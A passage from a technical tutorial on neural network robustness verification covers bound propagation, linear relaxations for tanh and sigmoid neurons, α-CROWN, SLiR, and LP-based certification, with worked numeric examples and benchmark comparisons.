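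Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed CROWN-IBP for training, where the verifier must compute bounds for a batch of images at every step and full CROWN would be too slow. In most of their runs, training starts with the CROWN-IBP bound and gradually shifts to the interval bound. In 2019 they reached a verified error of 7.02% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, compared with 8.21% for the best earlier result in their comparison. A network trained this way has adapted to interval bounds, so the result does not show that the shortcut is equally harmless for networks trained normally.

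### The forward pass

Forward propagation keeps two linear functions of the inputs for every neuron, one a lower bound on its value and the other an upper bound. It starts from the inputs, where both functions are x_i.

At a weighted sum, the new upper function combines the upper functions of inputs with positive weights and the lower functions of inputs with negative weights. The new lower function does the opposite. Concretising the two functions gives the neuron's pre-activation bounds l and u, which determine its relaxation lines. At the activation, we substitute the upper function of y into the upper line and the lower function of y into the lower line. This requires lines with nonnegative slopes, which all of CROWN's and DeepPoly's lines for tanh and sigmoid have. One sweep through the network bounds every neuron, so the hidden layers don't need separate passes.

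For f and for g = 2·z1, the forward pass gives the same bounds as the backward pass. The two differ when a neuron reaches the output by more than one path. To see this, write g in a roundabout way:

g = (z1 + z2) + (z1 − z2).

We can treat the two brackets as neurons p and q in an extra layer without an activation function. The backward pass starts with p + q. Multiplying by the weights gives z1 a coefficient of 1 + 1 = 2 and z2 a coefficient of 1 − 1 = 0. This removes z2 before the verifier has to choose a line for it, and the bound is 2.725 as before.

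The forward pass has to bound p and q first. With CROWN's lines it gets

p ≤ 1.1632·x1 + 0.3982 and q ≤ 1.1632·x2 + 0.3982,

and their sum has a maximum of 3.123. The upper function of p contains the upper line of z2, while that of q contains its lower line. These no longer cancel. The difference between 3.123 and 2.725 is 0.398, exactly the distance between the two lines of z2. Intervals, which don't cancel anything, give 3.856 for g in this form.

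Given the same lines, the backward bound is never looser than the forward one, because the backward pass adds up all of a neuron's influence on the output before it picks a line. Xu and colleagues work through an example with a ReLU network that has two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. The lower bound on its output is −42 with the backward pass and −56 with either the forward pass or intervals. The true minimum is −33, at the input (2, 1.5).

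The gap comes from one neuron in the first hidden layer, which influences the output along two paths. Once the second layer's lines are in place, the paths have coefficients of −3.5 and +2. The backward pass adds these coefficients and multiplies the neuron's upper line by the sum, −1.5. The upper line reaches 7, so the backward pass subtracts 10.5 for this neuron. The forward pass multiplies the upper line by −3.5 and the lower line by +2. The lower line is 0 in this example, so the second path adds nothing and the forward pass subtracts 24.5.

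### Choosing a mode

The forward pass stores one coefficient per input for every neuron, so its computation grows with the number of inputs, while the backward pass keeps one row for every neuron to be bounded, so its computation grows with the number of those neurons. auto_LiRPA, a software library by Xu and colleagues, offers both modes and can mix them by taking the hidden-layer bounds from a method that needs less computation and the final bound from a backward pass.

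| Hidden-layer bounds from | Final bound from | Approximate cost, in network evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| intervals | intervals | a small constant |
| intervals | backward pass | number of outputs |
| forward pass | forward pass | number of inputs |
| forward pass | backward pass | number of inputs plus number of outputs |
| backward passes | backward pass | number of hidden neurons plus number of outputs |

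The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 hidden neurons. By this count, bounding the hidden layers with a forward pass and the outputs with a backward pass takes about 10 evaluations, while full CROWN takes about 305, which makes the forward pass attractive for such controllers. An MNIST classifier has 784 inputs and 10 outputs, so a forward pass takes about 784 evaluations, while bounding the hidden layers with intervals and the outputs with a backward pass takes about 10. Xu and colleagues also suggest forward propagation for networks that generate data, which can have many more outputs than inputs.

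We can sometimes choose the number of outputs. In training, Xu and colleagues treat the loss (the single number that training minimises) as the network's output instead of bounding one margin per class, so the final pass carries a single row regardless of the number of classes. This let them train with linear bounds on a data set of 200 classes, where the version with separate margins ran out of memory.

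The difference in precision between the modes depends on the network. In the same 2020 paper, Xu and colleagues verified sentiment classifiers against synonym replacements. One was an ordinarily trained transformer with 82.0% accuracy. They could prove that its label stays correct under any single replacement for 0.6% of test sentences with intervals, 60.6% with the forward pass, and 65.0% with forward bounds for the hidden layers and a final backward pass. With up to six replacements, the figures were 0.6%, 35.0% and 38.7%.

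An ordinarily trained LSTM, a recurrent network that applies the same sigmoid and tanh units to each word, did much worse. Even for one replacement, intervals verified only 0.6% of its sentences and both linear methods verified none, although its accuracy was 84.9%. Training LSTMs with interval hidden-layer bounds and a backward final pass raised verified accuracy to 76.6% for six replacements, with an ordinary accuracy of 79.4%. LSTMs trained with intervals alone reached 76.2%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

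### CROWN's first results on tanh and sigmoid

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN by measuring the largest ball around an image that it could certify. The certified radius is the largest ε for which the lower bound on the margin between the correct class and a chosen wrong class is positive. This radius has no direct formula, because a larger ε widens the pre-activation ranges and so changes all the lines. Zhang and colleagues found it by binary search, repeating the whole analysis for each trial ε.

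The ReLU networks came from the earlier Fast-Lin project, along with 100 random test images and a random wrong class for each. Zhang and colleagues trained the tanh and sigmoid networks themselves, tuning them to an accuracy close to that of the ReLU networks. For a three-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average results were:

| | ReLU | tanh | sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 radius | 3.00 | 2.48 | 2.94 |
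| ℓ2 radius | 0.508 | 0.273 | 0.445 |
| ℓ∞ radius | 0.0258 | 0.0118 | 0.0212 |
| Time in seconds | 1.25–1.37 | 1.61–1.78 | 1.61–1.76 |

All runs used a single processor core. Certifying a tanh network of this size in under two seconds was an advance at the time, since most competing methods handled only ReLU. On a six-layer network with 2,048 neurons per layer, trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the average time for tanh was between 60 and 90 seconds. The ℓ∞ radius for tanh was 0.00055, about half of the 0.00114 for ReLU. The comparison leaves out sigmoid because the sigmoid networks were much less accurate.

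A certified radius is a lower bound on the true one, so the smaller radii for tanh could mean either that the networks are less robust or that the lines are looser. For very small ReLU networks, Zhang and colleagues could compare CROWN's radii with exact ones from Reluplex, but no exact radii were available for tanh or sigmoid networks. Each radius also covers only one wrong class per image, so the radius against all nine would be the same or smaller.

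### Networks with branches

The CROWN paper covers plain chains of layers. Many later networks have branches, such as skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. Xu and colleagues extended both backward and forward propagation to any network without loops.

When a network branches, several later operations use the same value. In the backward pass, that value receives a coefficient from each of them, and the verifier has to add these coefficients before it chooses a line. In the rewritten form of g, for example, the neuron z2 receives +1 from p and −1 from q. A program that processed z2 separately for each path would use its upper line once and its lower line once, and would get the forward pass's 3.123.

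Xu and colleagues avoid this by giving each operation a counter, which starts at the number of later operations that use its result. The counter goes down by one each time one of those later operations is processed, and the backward pass moves on to the operation only when its counter reaches 0. Luna uses the same kind of counter. Visiting the operations in reverse topological order also works, because each operation then comes after everything that uses its result, although LeCates and Wu argue that this order would not be enough.

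At an addition with two inputs, the coefficients go down both branches. If the running constant did too, it would be counted twice where the branches meet. Counting a positive constant twice makes an upper bound looser than necessary, and counting a negative one twice can make it too low and therefore unsound. To avoid this, Luna sends the constant down only one branch, and Xu and colleagues keep a single constant for the whole pass, outside the network graph.

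Luna's plain CROWN analysis otherwise follows the 2018 scheme. It starts with an interval pass through the whole network, runs a separate backward pass for each layer that needs tighter pre-activation bounds, and finishes with a backward pass from the specification. Users can skip the middle stage, which gives CROWN-IBP. To save time, Luna skips the backward pass for layers without crossing neurons and for layers that depend directly on the inputs, whose interval bounds are already exact.

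Skipping layers without crossing neurons makes sense for ReLU, because a narrower range would not improve lines that are already exact. For a sigmoid neuron on a range such as [0.5, 2], the relaxation still has a gap, which a tighter range would reduce. The shortcut is sound for a sigmoid layer but loses precision. LeCates and Wu do not mention an exception for sigmoid.

Luna's published tests don't show how much this matters, because they use only ReLU networks. These networks come from 11 benchmark sets in the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. Luna's list of supported operations includes sigmoid (only under plain CROWN) but not tanh. Since tanh(y) = 2·sigmoid(2y) − 1, a user can convert a tanh network into a sigmoid network that computes the same function. The user doubles the weights and biases that feed the tanh neurons, doubles the weights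 that follow them, and subtracts the sum of each following neuron's original weights from its bias.

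## Choosing the lines to suit the property

CROWN's rule gives a tanh neuron on [−2, 2] one upper line, which touches the curve at 0.770. But the tangent at any point d from 0.770 to 2 is a valid upper line on this range, and the choice of d changes the bounds on f = z1 + z2 and g = 2·z1. Let t = tanh(d) be the height of the curve at d and s = 1 − t² its slope there. The tangent is then t + s·(y − d), and the backward pass gives

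f ≤ 2·(t + s·(1 − d)) and g ≤ 2·(t + s·(2 − d)).

| Tangent point d | Bound on f | Bound on g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.770 | 1.561 | 2.725 |
| 1 | 1.523 | 2.363 |
| 1.5 | 1.630 | 1.991 |
| 2 | 1.787 | 1.928 |

No tangent point is best for both outputs. The bound on f is smallest at d = 1 and the bound on g at d = 2, and each of these bounds equals the true maximum. The output f is largest at the input (1, 0), where both pre-activations are 1, and g is largest at (1, 1), where y1 is 2. In both cases the best tangent point is the neuron's pre-activation at the input that maximizes the output, because a tangent has no error where it touches the curve.

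Nobody knows a trained network's worst input in advance. A verifier can choose the lines by a fixed rule, which amounts to guessing where in its range each neuron will be at that input, or it can adjust the lines numerically for each property.

### The smallest area

Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, introduced the verifier VeriNet, which uses the upper line with the smallest area between it and the curve. The area under the curve doesn't depend on the line, so this is the line with the lowest average height. A line's average height over a range is its height at the midpoint, so the rule looks for the valid line that is lowest at (l + u)/2. There are three cases:

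1. If the chord is a valid upper line, it is the best one. Any other valid line is at least as high at both ends, and therefore everywhere in between.
2. Otherwise, if the tangent at the midpoint is valid, it is the best one, since it meets the curve there and no valid line can be lower.
3. Otherwise, the best line is the tangent at the smallest valid tangent point.

On [−2, 2] the midpoint is 0, and the tangent there is the line y, which is below the curve at the left end. The third case therefore applies, and VeriNet's line is the same as CROWN's, with bounds of 1.561 on f and 2.725 on g. The rules differ on lopsided ranges. For tanh on [−0.1, 3], the smallest-area rule gives the tangent at the midpoint, 1.45, which has an average height of 0.896. The average height is 1.45 for CROWN's upper line and 0.98 for DeepPoly's.

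For the third case, Henriksen and Lomuscio also replace the binary search with one that starts at d = u. Each step takes the slope of the line from the left end point to the curve at d, then moves d to the point right of 0 where the curve has that slope. For tanh, a slope of m occurs at y = artanh(√(1 − m)), so each step is a direct calculation. On [−2, 2], the values of d are 2, 0.907, 0.773 and 0.770. The values always approach the exact tangent point from the right, where every tangent is valid, so the search can stop after any step and still return a sound line. A binary search also tries values that are too small, such as 0.5 and 0.75 here, so it has to return the upper end of its last interval.

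Henriksen and Lomuscio tested VeriNet on DeepPoly's benchmark networks, one with sigmoid and one with tanh, each with 3,000 hidden neurons. VeriNet proved robustness for significantly more images than DeepPoly did, and they think VeriNet's choice of lines is the most likely reason. But the two tools also propagate bounds differently, and VeriNet adds a linear-programming step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lines.

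### The "provably tightest" lines

A small area between the lines doesn't guarantee a good bound on the output. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows this on a sigmoid network with the same inputs and first layer as the example here. The smallest-area lines give a lower bound of −0.079 on a margin, which is too low to prove that the margin is positive. The tangents at the two ends of each range enclose a much larger area, but they give a lower bound of 0.177, which proves it.

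Zhang, Wu and colleagues also compared three fixed rules on 20 sigmoid networks, using the average certified radius over 100 images. VeriNet's lines gave the largest radius on 13 networks, and those of DeepCert, a verifier by Wu and Zhang, gave the largest on the other seven. The radii from these two rules never differed by more than about 3%. On ranges where the curve is concave, DeepCert uses the tangent parallel to the chord, while VeriNet uses the tangent at the midpoint. The researchers also traced the ranges of the hidden neurons in two five-layer networks, one where VeriNet gave the larger radius and one where DeepCert did. In both networks, the tool with the larger radius had ranges that became narrower relative to the other's from layer to layer.

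They therefore define tightness for the whole network. A set of lines is network-wise tightest if no other set gives a smaller upper bound or a larger lower bound on any output. Finding such lines is a non-convex problem in general, but a simple rule solves it for a class of networks.

The rule considers only upper lines that meet the curve at the right end of the range, u, and lower lines that meet it at the left end, l. From each group it picks the line that leaves the smallest area between itself and the curve. For a crossing neuron, the upper line is usually the tangent at u and the lower line the tangent at l. If either tangent fails to bound the curve, the chord replaces it. DeepPoly's lines meet the curve at the same end points, but both use the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u, which can make them much flatter than necessary. For tanh on [−1, 3], for example, DeepPoly's lower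 line is at −0.722 when y = 3, while the tangent at −1 reaches 0.918, close to the curve's 0.995.

Their theorem says that these lines are network-wise tightest under two conditions:

- In each column of the first weight matrix, all entries have the same sign. Each input then moves every first-layer neuron in the same direction.
- All weights after the first layer are nonnegative.

Under these conditions, all neurons reach their largest values at the same corner of the input box, where every pre-activation equals its upper bound u. The upper line is exact at u, so the final bound has no error. But plain interval bound propagation is exact on these networks for the same reason and needs less computation. The theorem applies to each output separately. A margin subtracts one score from another, which introduces negative weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to a margin bounded as a single expression.

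In the example network, g depends only on z1, whose input weights are both positive, so the conditions hold for the part of the network that determines g. The rule puts the tangent at 2 and gives the exact bound of 1.928. For f, the conditions fail because x2 has weight +1 in y1 and −1 in y2. The rule gives a bound of 1.787, compared with 1.561 for the smallest-area line.

The experiments show the same dependence on the weights. Zhang, Wu and colleagues implemented the rule in a tool called NeWise and trained 22 sigmoid networks with only nonnegative weights. NeWise certified a larger average radius on all of them, 3% to 61% larger than with VeriNet's lines. The improvement of up to 251% in the paper's abstract is in the standard deviation of the radius across images, not the average radius. On one tanh network, the standard deviation was 0.0027 instead of 0.0008.

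On ordinary networks with mixed weights, the results depended on the architecture. For nine fully connected networks, NeWise's average radius was 5% to 12% smaller than VeriNet's and DeepCert's. For 11 convolutional networks it was larger, usually by less than 7% but once by 35%. Zhang, Wu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are more likely to behave monotonically because the neurons in a layer share their weights, but they didn't test this explanation.

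### Optimising the lines with α-CROWN

α-CROWN, a 2021 extension of CROWN, treats the choice of lines as an optimisation problem. Each neuron gets one or more adjustable parameters, such as a slope or a tangent point. As LeCates and Wu describe it, the procedure for an upper bound is:

1. Set the parameters to the values that CROWN's rule gives.
2. Run the backward pass with the current lines and concretise the result to get a number.
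3. Compute the derivative of that number with respect to every parameter.
4. Move each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the bound.
5. Move any parameter that has left its allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, and keep the smallest bound.

The third step needs no new mathematics, because the backward pass consists of multiplications, additions and sign tests, which software for training neural networks can differentiate automatically. α-CROWN keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the lines to reduce the bound, much as training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss.

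For f in the example, both neurons share one tangent point d, which starts at 0.770. The derivative of the bound with respect to d is −0.346 there, so a gradient descent step of size 0.5 moves d to 0.943 and lowers the bound from 1.561 to 1.525. A second step moves d to 0.981 and lowers the bound to 1.523, which matches the true maximum to three decimals.

For g, the derivative at the start is −1.851. A step size of 1 moves d to 2.621, past the end of the range, and projection moves it back to 2, where the bound is exact. The lower limit on d, 0.770, keeps the bound sound, because the tangent at any smaller d drops under the curve at the left end. Above the upper limit of 2, the tangent is still valid but looser than the tangent at 2 over the whole range.

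Every round uses valid lines, so its bound is sound. A verifier can stop as soon as the bound proves the property, or when time runs out. A single step can make the bound worse, so the procedure keeps the best bound found so far.

With one hidden layer, the problem is convex, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues use gradient descent to find the network-wise tightest lines. In their sigmoid example, this raises the lower bound on the margin from 0.177 to 0.307. With several layers, the problem is no longer convex, because the slopes of different layers multiply each other and the early lines also determine the ranges of later neurons. Gradient descent may then stop at a local optimum. (The next section compares optimised lines with the optimum of a linear program.)

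### Separate parameters for separate passes

The best lines for a neuron depend on the quantity being bounded. Take the extra neuron z3 = tanh(f) from the previous section, and let g be one of the outputs. To find the range of z3's pre-activation, the verifier needs an upper bound on f, for which z1's best tangent point is 1. In the final pass for g, z1's best tangent point is 2. α-CROWN can use a different line in each backward pass because both lines are valid for every input in the region.

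Luna therefore stores each parameter under two labels, one for the neuron's layer and one for the layer where the backward pass started. It also optimises the lower and upper bounds on the output in two separate runs. Separate runs matter even for ReLU, where the upper line of a crossing neuron is fixed and only the slope of the lower line is free. Both runs can use the lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient, and the best slope usually differs between them. For S-shaped functions, both lines can have free parameters, so a neuron typically needs two parameters.

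Luna optimizes all of its parameters for one objective, the bound on the output. Parameters from the hidden-layer passes affect this bound indirectly, by changing the pre-activation ranges and therefore the lines used later. LeCates and Wu chose not to add the width of the hidden ranges to the objective, because narrowing those ranges can conflict with tightening the output bound, and users would have to balance the two for each network.

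An optimization step can widen a hidden neuron's range, so Luna keeps the best lower and upper bounds found so far for each neuron. It ignores this selection when it computes derivatives. Otherwise, a parameter that currently gives a worse range than the stored one would have a derivative of 0, and the optimization could not improve it.

Choosing the lines freely also prevents a problem with CROWN's fixed rule, under which a narrower hidden range can make the final bound worse. Any line that is valid on a wide range is also valid on a narrower one, so narrowing the range never rules out a line that was available before. For z3, the fixed rule gave an upper bound of 1.185 with the narrower range. The best tangent points for all three neurons give 0.909, which is the true maximum.

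### Keeping S-shaped lines valid

Projection is easy for ReLU. The lower line of a crossing neuron is α·y, and every slope α from 0 to 1 is valid whatever l and u are. If a step takes α to 1.2, the verifier sets it back to 1.

For an S-shaped function, the valid tangent points depend on the input range. With tanh, the smallest valid tangent point for the upper line is 0.458 if the range starts at l = −1, 0.770 if l = −2 and 0.970 if l = −3. A tangent at 0.8 is sound for l = −2 but not for l = −3. The hidden ranges can change in every round, so the verifier has to recompute the limits each time. On some ranges, the chord is the best upper line and there is nothing to optimise. A programmer has to work out these cases for each activation function.

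Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, avoid this work by making the slope the only parameter. For any slope m, they compute the offset

b(m) = the maximum of σ(y) − m·y for y in [l, u],

and use m·y + b(m) as the upper line. This shifts a line of slope m up or down until it just touches the curve from above, so it is valid for any slope. The lower line uses the minimum instead.

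For tanh and sigmoid, the maximum has a simple solution. It occurs either at an end of the range or at a point where the curve has slope m, so the verifier only has to compare up to four values. For tanh, the points with slope m are ±artanh(√(1 − m)). (The formula printed in the paper has arctan in place of artanh, which implementers should correct.) With m = 0.42 on [−2, 2], the four candidates for the offset are:

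- −0.124 at y = −2
- −0.342 at y = −1
- 0.342 at y = 1
- 0.124 at y = 2

The largest is 0.342, so the line is 0.42y + 0.342, which is the tangent at 1 that gives the best bound on f.

Some slopes give valid lines that are never useful. With m = 0.7, the maximum is at the left end, which gives the line 0.7y + 0.436. This line meets CROWN's line, 0.5816y + 0.1991, at y = −2 and lies above it everywhere else on [−2, 2]. Lines with slopes below 0.0707, the slope of the curve at 2, are worse than the tangent at 2. The useful slopes are those of the upper edge of the curve's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the curve. On [−2, 2], this edge is a straight line from the left end to the tangent point at 0.770, followed by the curve, so its slopes run from 0.5816 down to 0.0707. Kern and colleagues prove that steeper and flatter slopes can be left out without loss.

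They estimate the hull from sampled points. This can't make a line unsound, since the offset is computed for whatever slope the optimiser chooses. Instead of projecting the slope back after each step, they write it as

m = m_min + (m_max − m_min)·sigmoid(θ)

and optimise θ, which can be any real number. In tests with other activation functions, optimising the slope directly made the result very sensitive to the step size. On one network, it reduced the number of certified images from 32 to 24.

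The problem is also convex for one hidden layer because of the form of the offset, which is the maximum of σ(y) − m·y over y. For each fixed y, this expression is linear in m, and a maximum of linear functions is convex.

### Results on sigmoid and tanh networks

Kern and colleagues compared their method, SLiR, with α-CROWN on two digit classifiers from DeepPoly's benchmark suite, each with six layers of 500 neurons. They used 100 MNIST images and allowed every pixel to change by up to 8/255. Both methods ran on four processor cores and took 20 gradient steps for each output bound. The times are totals for all images.

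| Method | Sigmoid: certified | Sigmoid: time | Tanh: certified | Tanh: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN, starting lines | 27 | 16.3 s | 10 | 18.5 s |
| α-CROWN, optimised | 33 | 3,185 s | 20 | 3,579 s |
| SLiR, starting lines | 29 | 205 s | 16 | 201 s |
| SLiR, optimised | 33 | 4,966 s | 21 | 4,953 s |

Optimisation doubled the number of images that α-CROWN could certify on the tanh network, but took almost 200 times as long as the starting lines. On the sigmoid network, the same extra time added only six images. It makes sense to try the starting lines first and optimise only where they fail.

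The starting lines matter most when there is no time to optimise. SLiR begins by searching for slopes that leave a small area between the two lines. On the tanh network, its starting lines certified 16 images, compared with 10 for α-CROWN's. After optimisation, the two methods differed by one image. For sigmoid and tanh, SLiR's optimised lines are about as good as α-CROWN's but take roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times as long to compute.

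SLiR's main advantage is that it works for other functions with little extra effort. Kern and colleagues needed 154 lines of code for a set of activation functions that takes 1,340 lines in α-CROWN. If there is no formula for the points where the curve has a given slope, SLiR encloses the curve between two chains of line segments before the optimisation starts, and computes all offsets from these segments. This only requires a limit on how steep the function can be. On the sigmoid network, this version certified 31 images instead of 33.

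The paper's headline claim of up to 7.8 times as many verified properties comes from a network with the activation function y·tanh(y), known as LiSHT. SLiR certified 86 images on this network, compared with 11 for an earlier method that precomputes its lines and 9 for α-CROWN, which has no special rule for LiSHT. SLiR showed no gain that large for sigmoid or tanh.

### Luna and auto_LiRPA

Two programs can run the same procedure and still return different bounds, because α-CROWN leaves many details open. LeCates and Wu compared Luna, which is written in C++, with auto_LiRPA, the Python library behind the two top verifiers of the 2024 and 2025 VNN-COMP competitions. They used the 11 sets of ReLU benchmarks from 2025, with 20 optimisation rounds, a step size of 0.5 and a limit of 300 seconds per instance. These are some of the results on 40 processor cores, with Luna's figure first:

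| Benchmark set | Instances | Average width of output range | Average time (s) | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (cifar100) | 200 | 4.63 / 4.62 | 44.9 / 136.6 | 170 / 100 |
| Controller approximation (linearizenn) | 60 | 43.4 / 48.5 | 3.0 / 6.6 | 60 / 60 |
| Collision avoidance (acasxu) | 184 | 867 / 883 | 1.4 / 6.2 | 184 / 184 |
| Lattice networks (tllverifybench) | 32 | 208 / 213 | 18.6 / 45.0 | 32 / 20 |
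| Sentence classifiers (safenlp) | 1,046 | 18.8 / 18.8 | 0.5 / 5.1 | 1,046 / 1,046 |

Luna's ranges were narrower on average than auto_LiRPA's in five of the 11 sets, equal in four and wider in two, by at most 0.22%. Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 instances within the limit, and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. On a graphics processor, both tools finished every instance, and Luna was typically two to three times as fast.

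On the smallest networks, most of the difference in time comes from start-up, which takes Luna about 0.5 seconds and auto_LiRPA about 4.8. Start-up accounts for nearly the whole gap on the sentence classifiers but only a small part of it on the image classifiers. LeCates and Wu attribute the differences in width partly to Luna's separate parameters and its stored hidden ranges, but they compared only the complete tools, so the effect of each choice is unknown. An instance also counts as finished if the answer is "unknown", so these figures don't show which tool proves more properties.

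Luna optimises ReLU slopes but not yet the lines of sigmoid neurons. Optimising the lines for a sigmoid or tanh network therefore still requires auto_LiRPA, with either α-CROWN's own rules or SLiR, which Kern and colleagues built into that library.

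## Passing the bounds to a linear program

A backward pass uses only one line for each neuron, even when several are valid. A linear program (LP) can use all of them at once, so it can get a tighter bound from the same pre-activation ranges. However, the LP takes far longer, and its bound is usually still not exact, whichever lines it uses.

### Writing the network as constraints

The LP has one variable for every input, every pre-activation y and every neuron output z. It has four kinds of constraint:

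- the limits on the inputs
- the equations y = Wz + b for the weighted sums, which are exact
- the relaxation lines, with one inequality z ≤ αy + γ for each upper line of a neuron and one inequality z ≥ αy + γ for each lower line
- the ranges l ≤ y ≤ u and σ(l) ≤ z ≤ σ(u) from bound propagation

For f = z1 + z2 in the example network, with CROWN's and DeepPoly's upper lines together, the LP is to maximise z1 + z2 subject to

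−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

y1 = x1 + x2, y2 = x1 − x2

z1 ≤ 0.5816·y1 + 0.1991, z1 ≤ 0.0707·y1 + 0.8227

z2 ≤ 0.5816·y2 + 0.1991, z2 ≤ 0.0707·y2 + 0.8227

−2 ≤ y1, y2 ≤ 2, −0.964 ≤ z1, z2 ≤ 0.964,

plus the matching lower lines, which play no part in this maximum.

The values that the network computes from any allowed input satisfy all of these constraints, so the LP's maximum is never below the true maximum and the bound is sound. The bound can be too high because the constraints also allow values that the network never produces. The solver returns the point where it found the maximum, and running the network once on the inputs at that point shows whether they are a real counterexample.

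Bound propagation has to run before the LP is written, because the LP's constraints on tanh depend on l and u. Over an unlimited range, any sloping line crosses tanh, so the only valid bounds are horizontal lines such as z ≤ 1. With those, the LP gives f ≤ 2, which is looser than the 1.928 from plain intervals.

### One line on each side

If each neuron has only one upper and one lower line, the LP gives the same bound as the backward pass. Kern and colleagues note that the two agree "under mild conditions".

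The upper bound from the backward pass is never below the LP's maximum. Each substitution replaces a z with a line that bounds it, and that line is one of the LP's constraints. The final bound therefore holds for every feasible point of the LP, including points the network cannot produce.

The LP also reaches the backward pass's bound. To find a point that does so:

1. Take the input that maximises the linear function at the end of the backward pass.
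2. Compute the first layer's y values from this input.
3. Set each z to the height of the line that the backward pass selected for that neuron.
4. Compute the next layer's y values from these z values, and continue up to the output.

Every substitution in the backward pass is an equality at this point, so the output equals the bound. The point satisfies the weighted sums and the selected lines by construction. It must also satisfy the constraint from each neuron's other line, which it does if y lies in [l, u], because the lower line is below the upper one there. If the verifier computed l and u by backward passes with the same lines, these bounds hold for every point that satisfies the earlier layers' constraints, so y lies in [l, u].

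For f with CROWN's lines, one such point is the input (1, 0). Both y values are 1, both z values are 0.781, and their sum is 1.561, which equals the bound from the backward pass.

The argument fails if the LP has extra constraints. For g = 2·z1 with CROWN's lines, the construction gives z1 = 1.362 at y1 = 2, which violates the limit z1 ≤ 0.964. With that limit, the LP gives the exact maximum of 1.928 instead of 2.725. The limits on z act as two more lines, both horizontal. DeepPoly's lines already stay inside these limits, so adding the limits to them changes nothing. Ranges for y from a tighter method can also exclude the constructed point.

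### Several lines at once

Each additional line adds only one inequality to an LP, so the LP avoids the exponential growth that limits DeepPoly to one line on each side.

A third output, h = 3·z1 + z2, shows what several lines can achieve. Its true maximum is 3.194, near the input (1, 0.366), and plain intervals give 3.856. The bounds in this table use only the upper lines named in the first column, without the limits on z:

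| Upper lines for each neuron | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN's | 1.561 | 2.725 | 4.286 |
| DeepPoly's | 1.787 | 1.928 | 3.715 |
| Both | 1.561 | 1.928 | 3.379 |
| Both, and the tangent at 1 | 1.523 | 1.928 | 3.321 |
| True maximum | 1.523 | 1.928 | 3.194 |

For f and g, the LP with both lines gives the better of the two separate bounds. Adding the tangent at 1 makes the bound on f exact as well.

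For h, the LP with both lines gives a smaller bound than either line alone. A weighted average of two valid upper lines is also a valid upper line, and the LP in effect finds the best average. For z1, the weights are 0.241 on CROWN's line and 0.759 on DeepPoly's. The averaged line has a slope of 0.194, a third of the slope of CROWN's line for z2, so the x2 terms in 3·z1 + z2 cancel. A backward pass with these two lines also returns 3.379. The solver finds such weights for every neuron at the same time.

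### One LP or thousands

The simplest approach takes all the hidden ranges from bound propagation and solves one LP for each output expression. A ten-class network needs nine LPs, one for each margin.

A verifier can also use LPs to tighten the hidden ranges. For each neuron in a layer, it solves one LP to maximise y and another to minimise it. It then redraws the neuron's lines on the narrower range before moving to the next layer. For the extra neuron z3 = tanh(f), a backward pass with CROWN's lines put f between −1.561 and 1.561. Two LPs that include the tangents at 1 and −1 narrow this to the exact range, −1.523 to 1.523. Redrawing CROWN's two lines for z3 on that range reduces the distance between them from 0.269 to 0.258.

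The amount of computation rises steeply with the size of the network. A digit classifier with 784 inputs and six hidden layers of 500 neurons has 6,784 LP variables and 3,000 equations containing about 1.6 million weights. One backward pass for a single output takes about 1.6 million multiplications, while an LP solver has to work through a system of this size many times. Tightening the hidden ranges takes 5,000 LPs, because the first layer's ranges are already exact and each of the other 2,500 neurons needs two. At one second per LP, this would take 83 minutes per image on one processor core. The LPs within a layer are independent and can run in parallel, but the layers must be processed in order.

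### An early LP verifier for sigmoid classifiers

Lin, Yang and colleagues made an early application of linear programming to sigmoid networks in *Robustness Verification of Classification Deep Neural Networks via Linear Programming* (2019). Their tool, RobustVerifier, computes the hidden neurons' ranges with plain interval arithmetic and uses an LP only for the output. For each neuron, it takes the tangent at the midpoint of the range and shifts it up and down until the two parallel lines enclose the curve over that range. It also includes the limits σ(l) ≤ z ≤ σ(u) as constraints.

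These lines fit the curve well on narrow ranges but poorly on wide ones. For tanh on [−2, 2], the tangent at the midpoint is z = y, which must move up by 1.036 to stay above the curve. At y = 1 the upper line then allows an output of 2.036, so only the limit z ≤ 0.964 matters. The LP's bound on f is 1.928, no better than the bound from interval arithmetic.

Implementers should not copy the paper's final LP as printed. To handle all rival classes at once, Lin and colleagues introduce a variable t, require every margin to be at least t, and maximise t. But the input is also a variable, so maximising t finds the input with the best margins instead of the worst. The input that supplied the label is always in the region and has positive margins, so the printed LP would certify every network. The paper's success rates are far below 100%, which suggests that their code solved the intended problem.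 A correct version minimises each margin in a separate LP.

The main experiments used MNIST images and changed only a 5 × 5 pixel block in the top left corner. Lin and colleagues measured the share of images for which each tool found either a proof or a counterexample. For changes of up to 0.2 and networks with five layers, the share of 10,000 images was 87.9% for RobustVerifier, 83.9% for plain intervals, and 64.7% for an extended version of NEVER, an abstraction-refinement tool from 2010. With ten layers, the figures fell to 34.7%, 14.2% and 12.4%.

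The LP's advantage over intervals was small in the shallower networks and larger in the deeper ones. Part of this advantage comes from how the paper counts results, because the interval method can only prove robustness, while RobustVerifier can also return counterexamples. The paper doesn't compare RobustVerifier with CROWN or DeepPoly.

Lin and colleagues also report results for photographs, on networks with at least 180,000 neurons. The count is this high because it includes the input values, of which a colour photograph of 300 × 200 pixels has 180,000. The hidden layers had between 40 and 150 neurons each.

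### The convex relaxation barrier

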